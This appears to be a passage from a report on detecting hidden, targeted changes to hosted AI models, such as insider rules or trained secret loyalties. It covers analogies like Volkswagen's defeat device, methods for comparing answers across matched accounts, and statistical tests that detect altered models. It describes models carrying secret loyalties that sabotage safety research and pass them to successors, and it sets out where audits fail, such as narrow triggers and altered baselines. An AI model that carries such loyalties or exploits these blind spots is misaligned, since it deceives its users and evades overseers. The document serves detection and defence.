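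Trained loyalties can also last longer than serving-layer rules. One of Banerjee's examples is a model that sabotages safety research and makes sure its successor inherits the loyalty. A serving-layer rule normally doesn't spread beyond the system where somebody put it, and it ends when somebody deletes it.

Banerjee thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than AI systems that develop bad goals by accident, and some of Banerjee's five reasons apply here. Loyalties at different AI companies are unlikely to match, so comparing rival models helps detect them, as it does with serving-layer rules. The list of people who might plausibly want a model's loyalty is also short enough to search. Banerjee adds that defenders need to catch a loyalty only once per beneficiary, but this is less reassuring when an insider can write separate rules for separate customers. Finding a rule for one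 bank gives investigators a strong reason to look for others, but it doesn't show whether another bank has one.

### Whether narrow changes are the main danger

Narrow changes are arguably the most worrying because complaints alone would probably never reveal them. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found a similar problem when they trained narrow loyalties into versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Auditors who could only question the models, and had a realistic amount of access, failed to tell them from normal ones. Asking directly about the loyalty never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what they were looking for.

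Others think narrow changes confer too little power to be the main concern. Banerjee worries most about loyalties that are broad on at least one dimension, because a widely used AI system could help a small group seize power. That excludes a model that gives one bank's staff one fixed recommendation, which is narrow on both dimensions. Such a change may cost the bank millions, but it would not let anyone take over a country.

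An insider could try to gain more power by adding many narrow rules, but each one raises the risk of discovery. Suppose each rule independently has a 5% chance of being discovered in a year. A single rule would probably go undiscovered that year, but with 20, the chance that somebody finds at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The real risk is probably higher, because one discovery would prompt a search for the rest.

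The disagreement is partly about whose losses count. The bank can reasonably fear a narrow change most, since it is the only victim and can expect little help from other users. A government worried about its own survival can reasonably ignore most narrow changes, but not all. Banerjee's model that sabotages safety research is still on the list of serious threats despite its narrow trigger, because it chooses its own actions and affects such important work. A change that reached only a country's armed forces, or only the staff building an AI company's next model, would also have very wide consequences. For most other tenants, the reasonable worry is fraud or favouritism.

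### Volkswagen, Uber and ASUS

Three older cases of software that secretly treated some people differently give a rough test of the argument about reach, precision and deniability. None of the best-documented examples of such software involves a language model.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. The emissions controls worked properly during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. The company was singling out the inspectors by showing them a cleaner car than the one ordinary drivers got.

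This lasted about seven years and affected some 11 million cars worldwide. Drivers had almost no chance of noticing, because nitrogen oxides are hard to detect without instruments. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars on real roads with portable equipment on board. In results published in May 2014, one Volkswagen exceeded the limit by 15 to 35 times and another by 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

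Volkswagen then spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It could plausibly deny cheating while outsiders had only measurements. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it later pleaded guilty, an employee told California's regulators in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions, that the cars behaved differently in tests. The company admitted the deception in September, after regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 models. Once regulators knew about the condition in the software, nobody could call the cars' behavior a fault. The case also suggests that an auditor of a hosted AI model may be the one getting special treatment.

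Uber's tool, Greyball, was much more precise. From about 2014, Uber used it against officials who were trying to catch its drivers working where the service was restricted or illegal. The officials saw a false version of the app with cars that weren't there, and if they managed to book a ride, the driver cancelled. To identify these officials, Uber had to gather information about them, including whether their payment cards were linked to government institutions. Portland later found that Uber had tagged fewer than 20 accounts in the city.

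In Portland in 2014, a newspaper filmed an inspector trying and failing to get a ride, but it looked like bad luck. The public did not learn the reason until March 2017, when four current and former employees described Uber's Greyball tool to the New York Times and supplied documents. Uber defended the tool as an intentional way to turn away people who broke its terms of service, such as those who might attack drivers. Within a week, it said it would stop using Greyball against officials.

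Uber's response qualifies the argument about deniability. A company caught with a rule aimed at particular people can still call it a policy, especially if its lawyers have approved it, as Uber's had. An insider acting alone doesn't have that defence. But a lone insider may have told no one, whereas dozens of Uber employees reportedly knew about Greyball, and any of them could have talked.

In the ShadowHammer attack, outsiders broke into the update system of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, and distributed an altered version of its update program between June and November 2018. The security company Kaspersky found the altered program on about 57,000 of its customers' computers and estimated that it had reached more than a million in total. The program checked each computer's network hardware address against a built-in list and downloaded more malicious software only if it found a match,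 so it did nothing visible on nearly all of them. Kaspersky recovered about 600 targeted addresses from its samples.

Users had nothing to notice, and the altered program carried genuine ASUS signatures. Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019, about seven months after it began, using a new method for finding suspicious code hidden in legitimate programs. The list of targets that made the attack precise became the best evidence of its purpose, because owners could check whether their computers were on it. Kaspersky could see whom the attackers had wanted to reach, but not what they had planned to install, because their server had already shut down.

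All three cases fit the idea that precise targeting hides a change from the public but leaves incriminating evidence. They differ in who could examine that evidence. Volkswagen's software was in cars that researchers could rent, and ShadowHammer's list was on a million computers that their owners could scan. Greyball's rules were on Uber's servers, where no outsider could examine them, and the program stayed secret until employees talked. A hosted AI model is most like Greyball because the bank can record the answers it gets, but the rule that produced them is on the provider's machines.

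## Comparing answers across accounts, regions and customers

A bank can't read the rules on its provider's machines, but its staff can ask the model a question, have someone outside the bank ask the same question, and compare the answers. A single pair proves little, so they need to compare many pairs and rule out the ordinary reasons for a difference.

### Running the comparison

If the bank's staff suspect that the model is pushing one supplier of computer systems, they should first write down a specific claim that the answers could disprove, such as "the model names this supplier first more often for us than for other customers". Anyone who decides what to count after reading the answers can nearly always find some difference between two accounts.

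The exact wording of answers matters because staff who count only whether a supplier appears could miss a change that moves it to the top. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 60,000 answers by asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, 50 times each, for both Germany and the United States. When two answers to the same question put different items first, both answers still included both items in about four cases out of ten.

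The bank then needs two matched groups of accounts, one belonging to the bank and one to people outside it, that are otherwise alike, with the same plan, language, country and settings. If the bank's administrators have given the model their own instructions, the outside accounts need the same instructions. Otherwise, those instructions may be the only reason the answers differ.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) show a good way to send the prompts in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They compared chat apps with APIs rather than one customer with another, but they also had to remove every other difference they could. They created new accounts on the same plan, switched off memory, used one network and opened a fresh chat for every question. Their software waited until all the sessions were ready, then sent the same prompt from each within seconds. It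 avoided pasting the text, because one app turned long pasted prompts into file attachments. An investigator who typed a prompt in one account and pasted it in another could mistake the resulting difference in answers for a change in the model.

Both groups should use the same model, reasoning effort and tools, and both should reach the model the same way, whether through the app or the API. In these tests, models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the apps, and changing the API's settings did not reliably close the gap. Some behaviour differs far more. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. A bank whose staff use the app shouldn't test through the API just because it is easier to automate.

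Whoever scores the answers should not know which account each one came from. Someone else can remove the account names, shuffle the answers and withhold the record of which account each came from until the scoring is finished. Mentions of the bank or its city should also be removed, because they can reveal the account. Blinding makes the scorer's mistakes more likely to affect both groups equally, though it won't prevent them. A language model can do most of the scoring if a person checks a sample.

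Finally, the bank should repeat the test on another day with new questions. A difference that disappears may have come from a product trial or a brief fault, although someone could also have removed the rule between tests.

### Ordinary reasons for a difference

Random sampling is the most obvious reason that answers to the same question differ. In *Ask Again*, two answers to the same question on the same service named different first items 32% of the time. Factual advice seems to be steadier. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked models 270 questions ten times each and rated GPT 5.5's answers consistent on 97% of the questions and Claude 4.7's on 92%. But according to one Claude answer, HTTPS, the standard for secure web connections, provides two guarantees, and according to another, it provides only one.

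The way to allow for chance is to measure it. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent every request twice under identical conditions and used the difference between these "twins" as a baseline. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues apply the same idea to pairs of services with a formula that also works for two accounts, A and B:

excess difference = ½ (s_AA + s_BB) − s_AB

Here s_AA is the average similarity of two answers from A, s_BB is the same for B, and s_AB is the average similarity of one answer from each. If two answers from the bank share 60% of their items, two from outside share 64%, and one from each share 50%, the excess difference is the average of 60 and 64, minus 50, or 12 percentage points. Zero means that answers from different accounts differ no more, on average, than repeated answers from the same account. This measure is useful when the bank has no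 particular supplier in mind, because it can reveal differences in the lists that nobody thought to look for.

Hardware adds variation that customers can't switch off. Providers' servers process several users' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change how the chips add up numbers, and rounding can then slightly change the result. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the effect is largest for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Sending prompts from both groups at the same times, on several days, should spread the effects of batching fairly evenly between them. This won't help if the bank's region always uses different chips, so at least some of the outside accounts should be in the same region.

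If someone tests one account on Monday and the other on Friday, a model update in between could make the answers differ. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may silently put a new version behind the same model name. Sending the prompts to both accounts at the same time solves this unless the update reaches one account before the other. In that case, repeating the test a week or two later may help, because both accounts may have the update by then.

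Memory and earlier conversation can have large effects on a model's answers. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) appended questions about pay, benefits, medicine, law and politics to real chatbot conversations and gave them to three models with public weights. Average recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, and average answers on the other subjects differed by less than five percentage points. But individual conversations differed by up to $20,000 in recommended salary and up to 50 points on the other subjects. The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor. An investigator comparing accounts therefore has more reason to control for what each account has recently discussed than for its owner's age.

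The effect of memory is harder to isolate in consumer apps. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users put the same prompts to their own accounts. When the prompt asked for recommended companies, Tesla appeared in 35% of the users' answers, compared with 93% of answers through the API. Personalisation probably explains part of that gap, but it may not explain all of it, because apps and APIs also differ when memory is off.

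Different services take a user's location from different signals. Chen and Koudas asked 300 questions and collected 31,200 answers through the companies' APIs. ChatGPT used the city that the software declared and ignored the network's location, while Gemini used the network's country and ignored the declared location. When asked which store has the cheapest groceries, Gemini recommended No Frills and Walmart on a Canadian network and Aldi and Lidl on a British one. Its sources also changed between countries for questions unrelated to place, such as which robot vacuum is best. If a London bank's internet traffic leaves through a server in Frankfurt, Gemini might treat its staff as customers in Germany. The two groups being compared therefore need the same declared location and network country.

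A location field can change a model's answers even when it doesn't name a place. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models everyday prompts unrelated to any place and supplied the user's country in a hidden instruction, a profile or both. One small model, Llama 3.1-8B, mentioned the location in up to 31.7% of its answers, compared with 0.04% without location information. When the field said "Unknown", the rate still reached up to 2.9%, and the model sometimes wrote about Unknown as if it were a country.

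The easiest way to control for regional law is to compare accounts in the same country. If the suspected target is the whole country, the investigator can compare it with a neighbour that has similar rules. For a country in the European Union, this could be another member state. A difference in answers between the two would make EU law an unlikely explanation, though national law could still be responsible.

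Product trials are a good reason to use several accounts on each side. Suppose a provider has put a random 10% of accounts into a trial. With one account on each side, there is an 18% chance that exactly one of them is in it. With three on each side, the chance that all three on one side are in the trial and none on the other is about one in 700. Extra accounts don't help if the provider enrols whole organisations, because all the bank's accounts would be in the trial. The bank would have to ask the provider about trials or compare its answers with those of several other organisations.

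Matched accounts may not differ much. Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested four models, using three accounts for each and asking every account the same 200 questions three times. Accuracy differed between accounts by about one percentage point or less on three of the models and by about three points on a ChatGPT model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is some evidence that ordinary routing treats matched accounts alike, but with 600 answers per account, the test could reliably detect only gaps of roughly four to six points.

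### When the model reacts to who the customer is

A model can treat customers differently even if nobody has changed the serving layer. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. The security company gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied a short, irrelevant description of the customer. It sent every combination of task and description five times, using 121 descriptions, for a total of 30,250 prompts. With no description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did.

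CrowdStrike ran the raw model itself, so DeepSeek's app and API could not have caused the difference. CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content may have had this side effect.

A model's medical advice can also change with the patient's identity. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases in 32 versions each, changing only the patient's identity. The models recommended mental-health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. All nine models showed similar patterns, so tampering by an insider at one company is unlikely to explain them.

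The bank can test for this kind of reaction by using an outside account to tell the model that it is working for a bank of the same size in the same city. If the outside answers shift towards the favoured supplier, the description alone can produce the bias. If they don't, it becomes more likely that the cause is something attached to the bank's accounts.

### How many answers are enough

If a change is unmistakable, like Grok's remarks about South Africa, one altered answer is enough to reveal it. If the change alters a share p of relevant answers, the chance that none of n relevant answers is altered is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%, so 299 relevant prompts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered answer. For p = 5%, 59 prompts are enough.

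These figures assume that every prompt has the same independent chance of producing an altered answer. Suppose instead that the change always affects one relevant question in 100 and never affects the other 99. Someone who picks one question at random and asks it 299 times still has a 99% chance of missing the change. Asking many different questions a few times each is much more likely to reveal it.

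A bias in how often the model recommends something requires a comparison of two rates. For rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of answers needed from each account is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). Telling a 10% rate from a 20% rate requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 answers per account.

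| What the investigator wants to detect | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| An unmistakable change in 5% of relevant answers | 59 |
| An unmistakable change in 1% of relevant answers | 299 |
| A rate of 20% instead of 10% | About 200 per account |
| A rate of 12% instead of 10% | About 3,800 per account |

Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid burdening the providers. At that pace, collecting 200 answers from one account would take about four hours, and collecting 3,800 would take more than three days.

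Repeated answers to one question are less informative than answers to different questions. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health advice, dealt with this by averaging three answers to each question and comparing the averages question by question. The bank can do the same. This also keeps the result from being distorted by a few questions on which the supplier always comes first.

As with complaint counts, checking many groups produces false alarms. If a regulator compares 200 segments of users with everyone else at the 5% level, about ten will look suspicious by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The regulator would then flag a segment only if a difference that large had less than a 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 probability of arising by chance. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less, but telling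 a 10% rate from a 20% rate then takes about 510 answers per account instead of 200.

CrowdStrike's result for Tibet looks weaker in this light. It collected 250 answers for each description, and two samples of that size would differ by as much as 19% and 27.2% about 3% of the time by chance. In 120 comparisons, three or four gaps that unlikely should appear by chance. The wider pattern is more convincing, because the descriptions that made the code worse included several that the Chinese government probably considers sensitive. The model also refused 45% of the time to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, while Western models almost always agreed.

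### Whose accounts to test

A tenant has to run the test from the ordinary accounts its staff use for work, because a rule tied to the tenant doesn't apply to personal accounts. A special test account inside the bank could miss a rule that covers only the people buying the new system. It could also be detected and given special treatment, as when Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced the cars' emissions during them.

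However, ordinary accounts come with months of history, which a matched comparison is meant to remove. The bank can ask its questions from the same accounts with memory on and then off. The staff's earlier chats are the likely cause of the supplier's advantage if it disappears when memory is off, and probably not the cause if it remains.

Rebuilding the chatbot elsewhere is no substitute for testing the original. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) notes that auditors can test faster by extracting a chatbot's system prompt and giving it to a publicly available model, but warns that the copy may not behave like the original. A copy made from the auditor's own account would also lack any instruction added only for the bank.

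For the same reason, an outside auditor's clean result is weak evidence about other customers. If the auditor gets 299 normal answers, that is good evidence that no unmistakable change affects more than 1% of relevant answers on the auditor's account, but hardly any evidence about the bank's. Testing inside randomly chosen tenants can also miss a change that reaches only a few. Even if each test were perfect, clean results from 59 tenants would support only the conclusion that fewer than 5% of all tenants are affected. At a provider with 50,000 tenants, almost 2,500 could still be affected. If only one is, the chance that it is among the 59 is about one in 850.

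Even testing from an affected account may not reveal a covert change. Auditors who questioned models from outside have missed behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition when they did not know the condition.

Automated testing can also break a provider's terms of service, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues warn. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), the researchers lost one test account after its network location appeared to be outside the United States. The bank's lawyers should read the contract before testing begins rather than ask the provider for permission, which could alert the insider.

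### Pooling results between customers

Customers can each test with fewer answers if they compare results with one another. Suppose 40 banks ask the same questions, and the supplier comes first in 20% of answers at one bank instead of the normal 10%. The other 39 banks provide a very precise baseline, so each bank needs only about 170 answers to detect such a difference, even with the Bonferroni correction for 40 tests. A bank working alone needs 200 of its own and another 200 from outside. The banks still have to record their settings, because unusual instructions could make one bank's results differ without any covert change.

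Pooling won't reveal a change that affects all 40 banks equally, so the group should include some customers from other industries.

In Wang, Ho and Koyejo's study, participants pooled answers by copying each prompt into their own account and pasting the reply into a shared survey. The researchers limited the survey to 13 prompts because people dropped out of longer versions. At that length, 23 volunteers in a region could supply 299 answers to help detect a change that affects the whole region. If a change affected only one account, its holder would have to supply all 299 alone, and few people would finish.

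Customers can also donate logs of their normal use. Logs contain questions no tester would think to ask, and they may date from before anyone was suspicious, as the stored sessions in Laurenzo's complaint did. But different customers rarely ask the same question in the same words, so logs are better for finding something to test than for proving a difference.

Confidentiality limits these comparisons. Even a bank's plan to buy a $20 million system may be secret, so the bank often can't share the questions most worth comparing. Banks can instead agree on a set of harmless questions and scoring rules, score their own answers, and share only the totals, such as "first in 34 of 170 answers". But outsiders then can't check the scoring or notice an oddity that the banks weren't counting. A financial regulator that already handles confidential records could hold the full answers and compare them.

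Wang, Ho and Koyejo want AI companies to give researchers anonymised or synthetic user profiles, which would make test accounts more realistic. The profiles would help researchers study personalisation, but researchers could still miss a rule aimed at one bank, because the rule may depend on the customer's identity, which anonymising removes.

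## Statistical tests that detect a changed model from its outputs

Counting how often a model names one supplier works only if the bank already suspects that supplier. Researchers have built more general tests that can detect a change without anyone specifying it in advance. Most of these researchers were concerned with companies that secretly swap in a cheaper model, not with insiders, but an investigator can use many of the same tests.

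The tests all compare answers from two sources, such as the same service in March and in June. A model has many possible answers to a question, and their probabilities form a distribution. The investigator collects a sample of answers from each source and calculates how often two samples from a single distribution would differ by at least as much as these two do. If that probability, called the p-value, is below a threshold chosen beforehand (often 5%), the investigator concludes that the two sources differ.

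### Log probabilities

It takes many sampled answers to estimate a model's output probabilities precisely. Suppose a model starts its answer to a question with "yes" 70% of the time, "no" 25% of the time and "maybe" 5% of the time, and a small change to its weights changes these figures to 69%, 25.5% and 5.5%. Someone who sees only the words would need about 33,000 answers from before the change and 33,000 from after it to tell 70% from 69%, according to the earlier formula for comparing two rates.

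Some APIs also return log probabilities, or logprobs, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens.

| First token | Probability before | Logprob before | Probability after | Logprob after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.700 | −0.357 | 0.690 | −0.371 |
| no | 0.250 | −1.386 | 0.255 | −1.366 |
| maybe | 0.050 | −2.996 | 0.055 | −2.900 |

Logprobs fluctuate between identical requests, because of batching and differences between chips, so the investigator has to average several requests from before the change and several from after it. "Maybe" has the largest change in logprob, although the model rarely outputs it. Logprobs can therefore provide evidence that would hardly ever show up in the text.

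### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that later researchers often use as a benchmark for their own. The test needs only text from two sources, such as a company's endpoint (its running service for a particular model) and a copy of the model run from published weights. The second source can also be the same endpoint at an earlier date.

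The test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same character or token. It averages these counts over many pairs of answers and combines the averages into a distance. This distance is twice the "excess difference" from the comparison of accounts, except that it uses matching characters or tokens instead of matching items. It is large when answers match others from the same source much better than they match answers from the other source.

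To get a p-value, the investigator can run a permutation test, which means pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and counting how often the random groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

Gao and colleagues used sets of 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages for the model to continue. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected an altered model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations were watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the wording, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test was much less likely to detect the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It detected a swap to a different model every time, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, where the rate was about 75%.

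Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang co-founded that company. The researchers disclose this and say that none of the nine companies saw the results before publication.

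The choice of prompts affected the verdicts. Fireworks' version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on the Wikipedia snippets but failed on programming tasks and chat instructions. Amazon's version of Llama 3 8B failed only on the chat instructions, so an auditor using just the Wikipedia prompts would have cleared both versions.

Model Equality Testing's biggest weakness is that ordinary changes in settings can trigger false alarms. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 trials comparing models with themselves under different temperatures and roles, such as customer support, and the test raised a false alarm in 29. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers, also warns against treating a pass as certification, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected.

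### Tests that need a trusted copy of the model

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with a copy of the model that the auditor runs, so the test is limited to models with public weights. A bank could use it on a hosted Llama model but not on Claude or ChatGPT.

The auditor sends each prompt once to the API and 100 times to the trusted copy, then scores every answer. At each position in an answer, the auditor uses the copy to rank all possible tokens by probability and records the rank of the token that the answer used. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks. An answer that uses the copy's most probable token at every position scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

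The auditor then finds where the API's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If 37 of them have lower scores and none has the same score, its position is 0.37. When both sources run the same model, the positions for many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor measures unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Here n is the number of prompts and rᵢ is the i-th smallest position. The sum is zero when the positions are perfectly even and large when they are bunched together. The API answers each prompt only once, so the auditor can send 100 different everyday questions instead of repeating a few.

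Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests sent to an altered model from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over those shares. When the alteration was a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, their test averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for Model Equality Testing. This is one of the closest experiments to an insider's hidden instruction, but these prompts change the model's whole manner, whereas a sentence about accounting software would leave most answers looking normal.

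The test was worse at detecting quantization. Its average detection rate was 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, and only about 0.05 for two of the three 8-bit versions, which is what false alarms alone would produce. It was better than Model Equality Testing at ignoring a formatting quirk. One API left out the space at the start of each answer, and Model Equality Testing flagged that API every time, but only 21% of the time once Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

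Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, also use a trusted copy of the model, but try to allow for legitimate settings. They measure each answer's surprisal (how improbable it is under the copy), adjust for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and count the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations too high. They set the alarm threshold by running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. They reason that a different setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces a few outliers.

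The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. When 10% of 200 requests went to a different model, the test had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 set-ups. Adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, calibrated to tolerate the same configurations, had zero power in the main comparisons. The test's developers ran these comparisons, so the size of its lead deserves some caution. The test also almost never detected long answers from one deployment of the previous release of the same model, even when a quarter of requests went to that deployment.

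One commercial endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and *API-TAIL* flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This suggests that the test could also detect a hidden instruction. But the list of legitimate configurations includes a default system prompt, so an instruction that changes the answers no more than that default prompt does would probably go undetected.

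### Log-probability tracking

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor one endpoint over time by sending it the letter "x" and requesting one token of output. They ignore the token itself and use only the logprobs returned with it.

One way to detect a change is to average each token's logprob over several requests before a given moment and over several after it, then average the absolute differences between the two across tokens. In the yes-no-maybe example, the differences are 0.014, 0.020 and 0.095, so the statistic is 0.043. A permutation test then shows whether random fluctuation could explain a difference that large.

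To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. They took five models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered versions of each by training it a little further, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They rated each detection method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect method.

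| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

Tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, one small adjustment of the weights after one example. It worked less well on LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

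Access is the main obstacle. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned logprobs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models, which ruled out the one-token request through OpenRouter.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and one was on xAI's Grok 4. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Without the providers' records, nobody can tell how many of the 37 were real or how many others the method missed. A bank with strong statistical evidence of a change may also get no explanation from its provider.

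### B3IT and prompts where the model is undecided

Most endpoints don't return logprobs, so a team with several of the same members developed B3IT, which needs only text. The method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

Suppose two tokens both have a raw score of 5.00, and a tiny change to the weights raises one of them to 5.01. At a temperature of 1, the chance of picking that token over the other rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is nearly impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now almost always produces the same one.

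To find border inputs, the investigator sends one or two thousand very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline. Later checks need only three answers to each. If two tokens are evenly tied, three answers to one prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, but all five prompts get three matching answers only about one time in a thousand.

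B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 on an expanded version of TinyChange, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. The researchers found border inputs on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how they searched. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement by Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. That announcement is better confirmation than the logprob study had, but the change was large, and a much cruder test might have caught it.

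B3IT fails when the API hides the first token the model writes, as two of Amazon's endpoints did by withholding the model's reasoning. It also needs a very low temperature, so it would probably lose most of its sensitivity on models such as Claude Sonnet 5 that ignore customers' temperature settings. A border input for one model rarely works for another, so the investigator will probably have to find new ones after a major official update.

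### Tests for resellers of model access

A customer who buys through a reseller can often also buy directly from the developer and compare the two. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses five prompts that each ask the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and the options they pick most often differ from model to model.

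The auditor collects 1,000 answers to each prompt from the official service and stores them. Each audit then needs 50 answers per prompt from the reseller, or 250 requests in total. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of choices for each prompt and gives a p-value. The auditor combines the five p-values with a formula called the Cauchy combination test:

T = average of tan[π × (½ − p)]

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the total, while a very small one adds a lot. If four prompts give 0.5 and one gives 0.001, T is about 64, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.005. One revealing prompt is therefore enough for the test to flag a change, even if the other four show nothing.

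Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, and nearly all produced very strong evidence of a swap. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. Auditing one of these four models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, after a one-off cost of up to $0.96 for the official answers.

If a reseller substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests, averaging over all the answers dilutes the evidence. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) instead counts the answers that look as if they came from a particular substitute, and raises an alarm when there are too many.

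Reseller tests differ in how they react to a changed system prompt. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its instructions and settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits after each minor change, such as a neutral system prompt. DeepSeek's model almost always failed after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after each large change, one of which only added a long neutral text. A buyer who wants to know only which model is running would call these failures false alarms, but someone investigating an insider would want to know about every one.

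Fang and colleagues designed their test to ignore such changes. It uses obscure factual questions that the official model answers the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, because other models are less likely to give the same answers. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense, and raised no false alarms in the 30 trials where Model Equality Testing did. But a test that ignores a customer-support role would probably also miss a hidden sentence favouring an accounting program.

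### What these tests can show about a targeted change

A clean result from one account is weak evidence about the others. Fang and colleagues found seven resellers that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low price and a higher one. The cheaper version failed the test at five of them, and the more expensive version failed at only one. An auditor who had bought only the more expensive version would have missed most of the failures.

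An investigator could instead compare answers from the bank's account with answers from a matched account outside the bank, since Model Equality Testing and the reseller test work on any two sets of answers. None of these papers includes this comparison, but the statistics allow it. The usual controls for comparing accounts would matter even more, because differences in ordinary settings easily trigger these tests.

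Log-probability tracking and B3IT, as their developers used them, compare an endpoint with its own earlier outputs. If an insider changed the model before monitoring began, the altered outputs become the baseline and the test will not detect the change. Reseller tests rely on the official service being sound. If an insider at the provider has altered that service for everyone, the reseller's answers will contain the same change and match the official ones.

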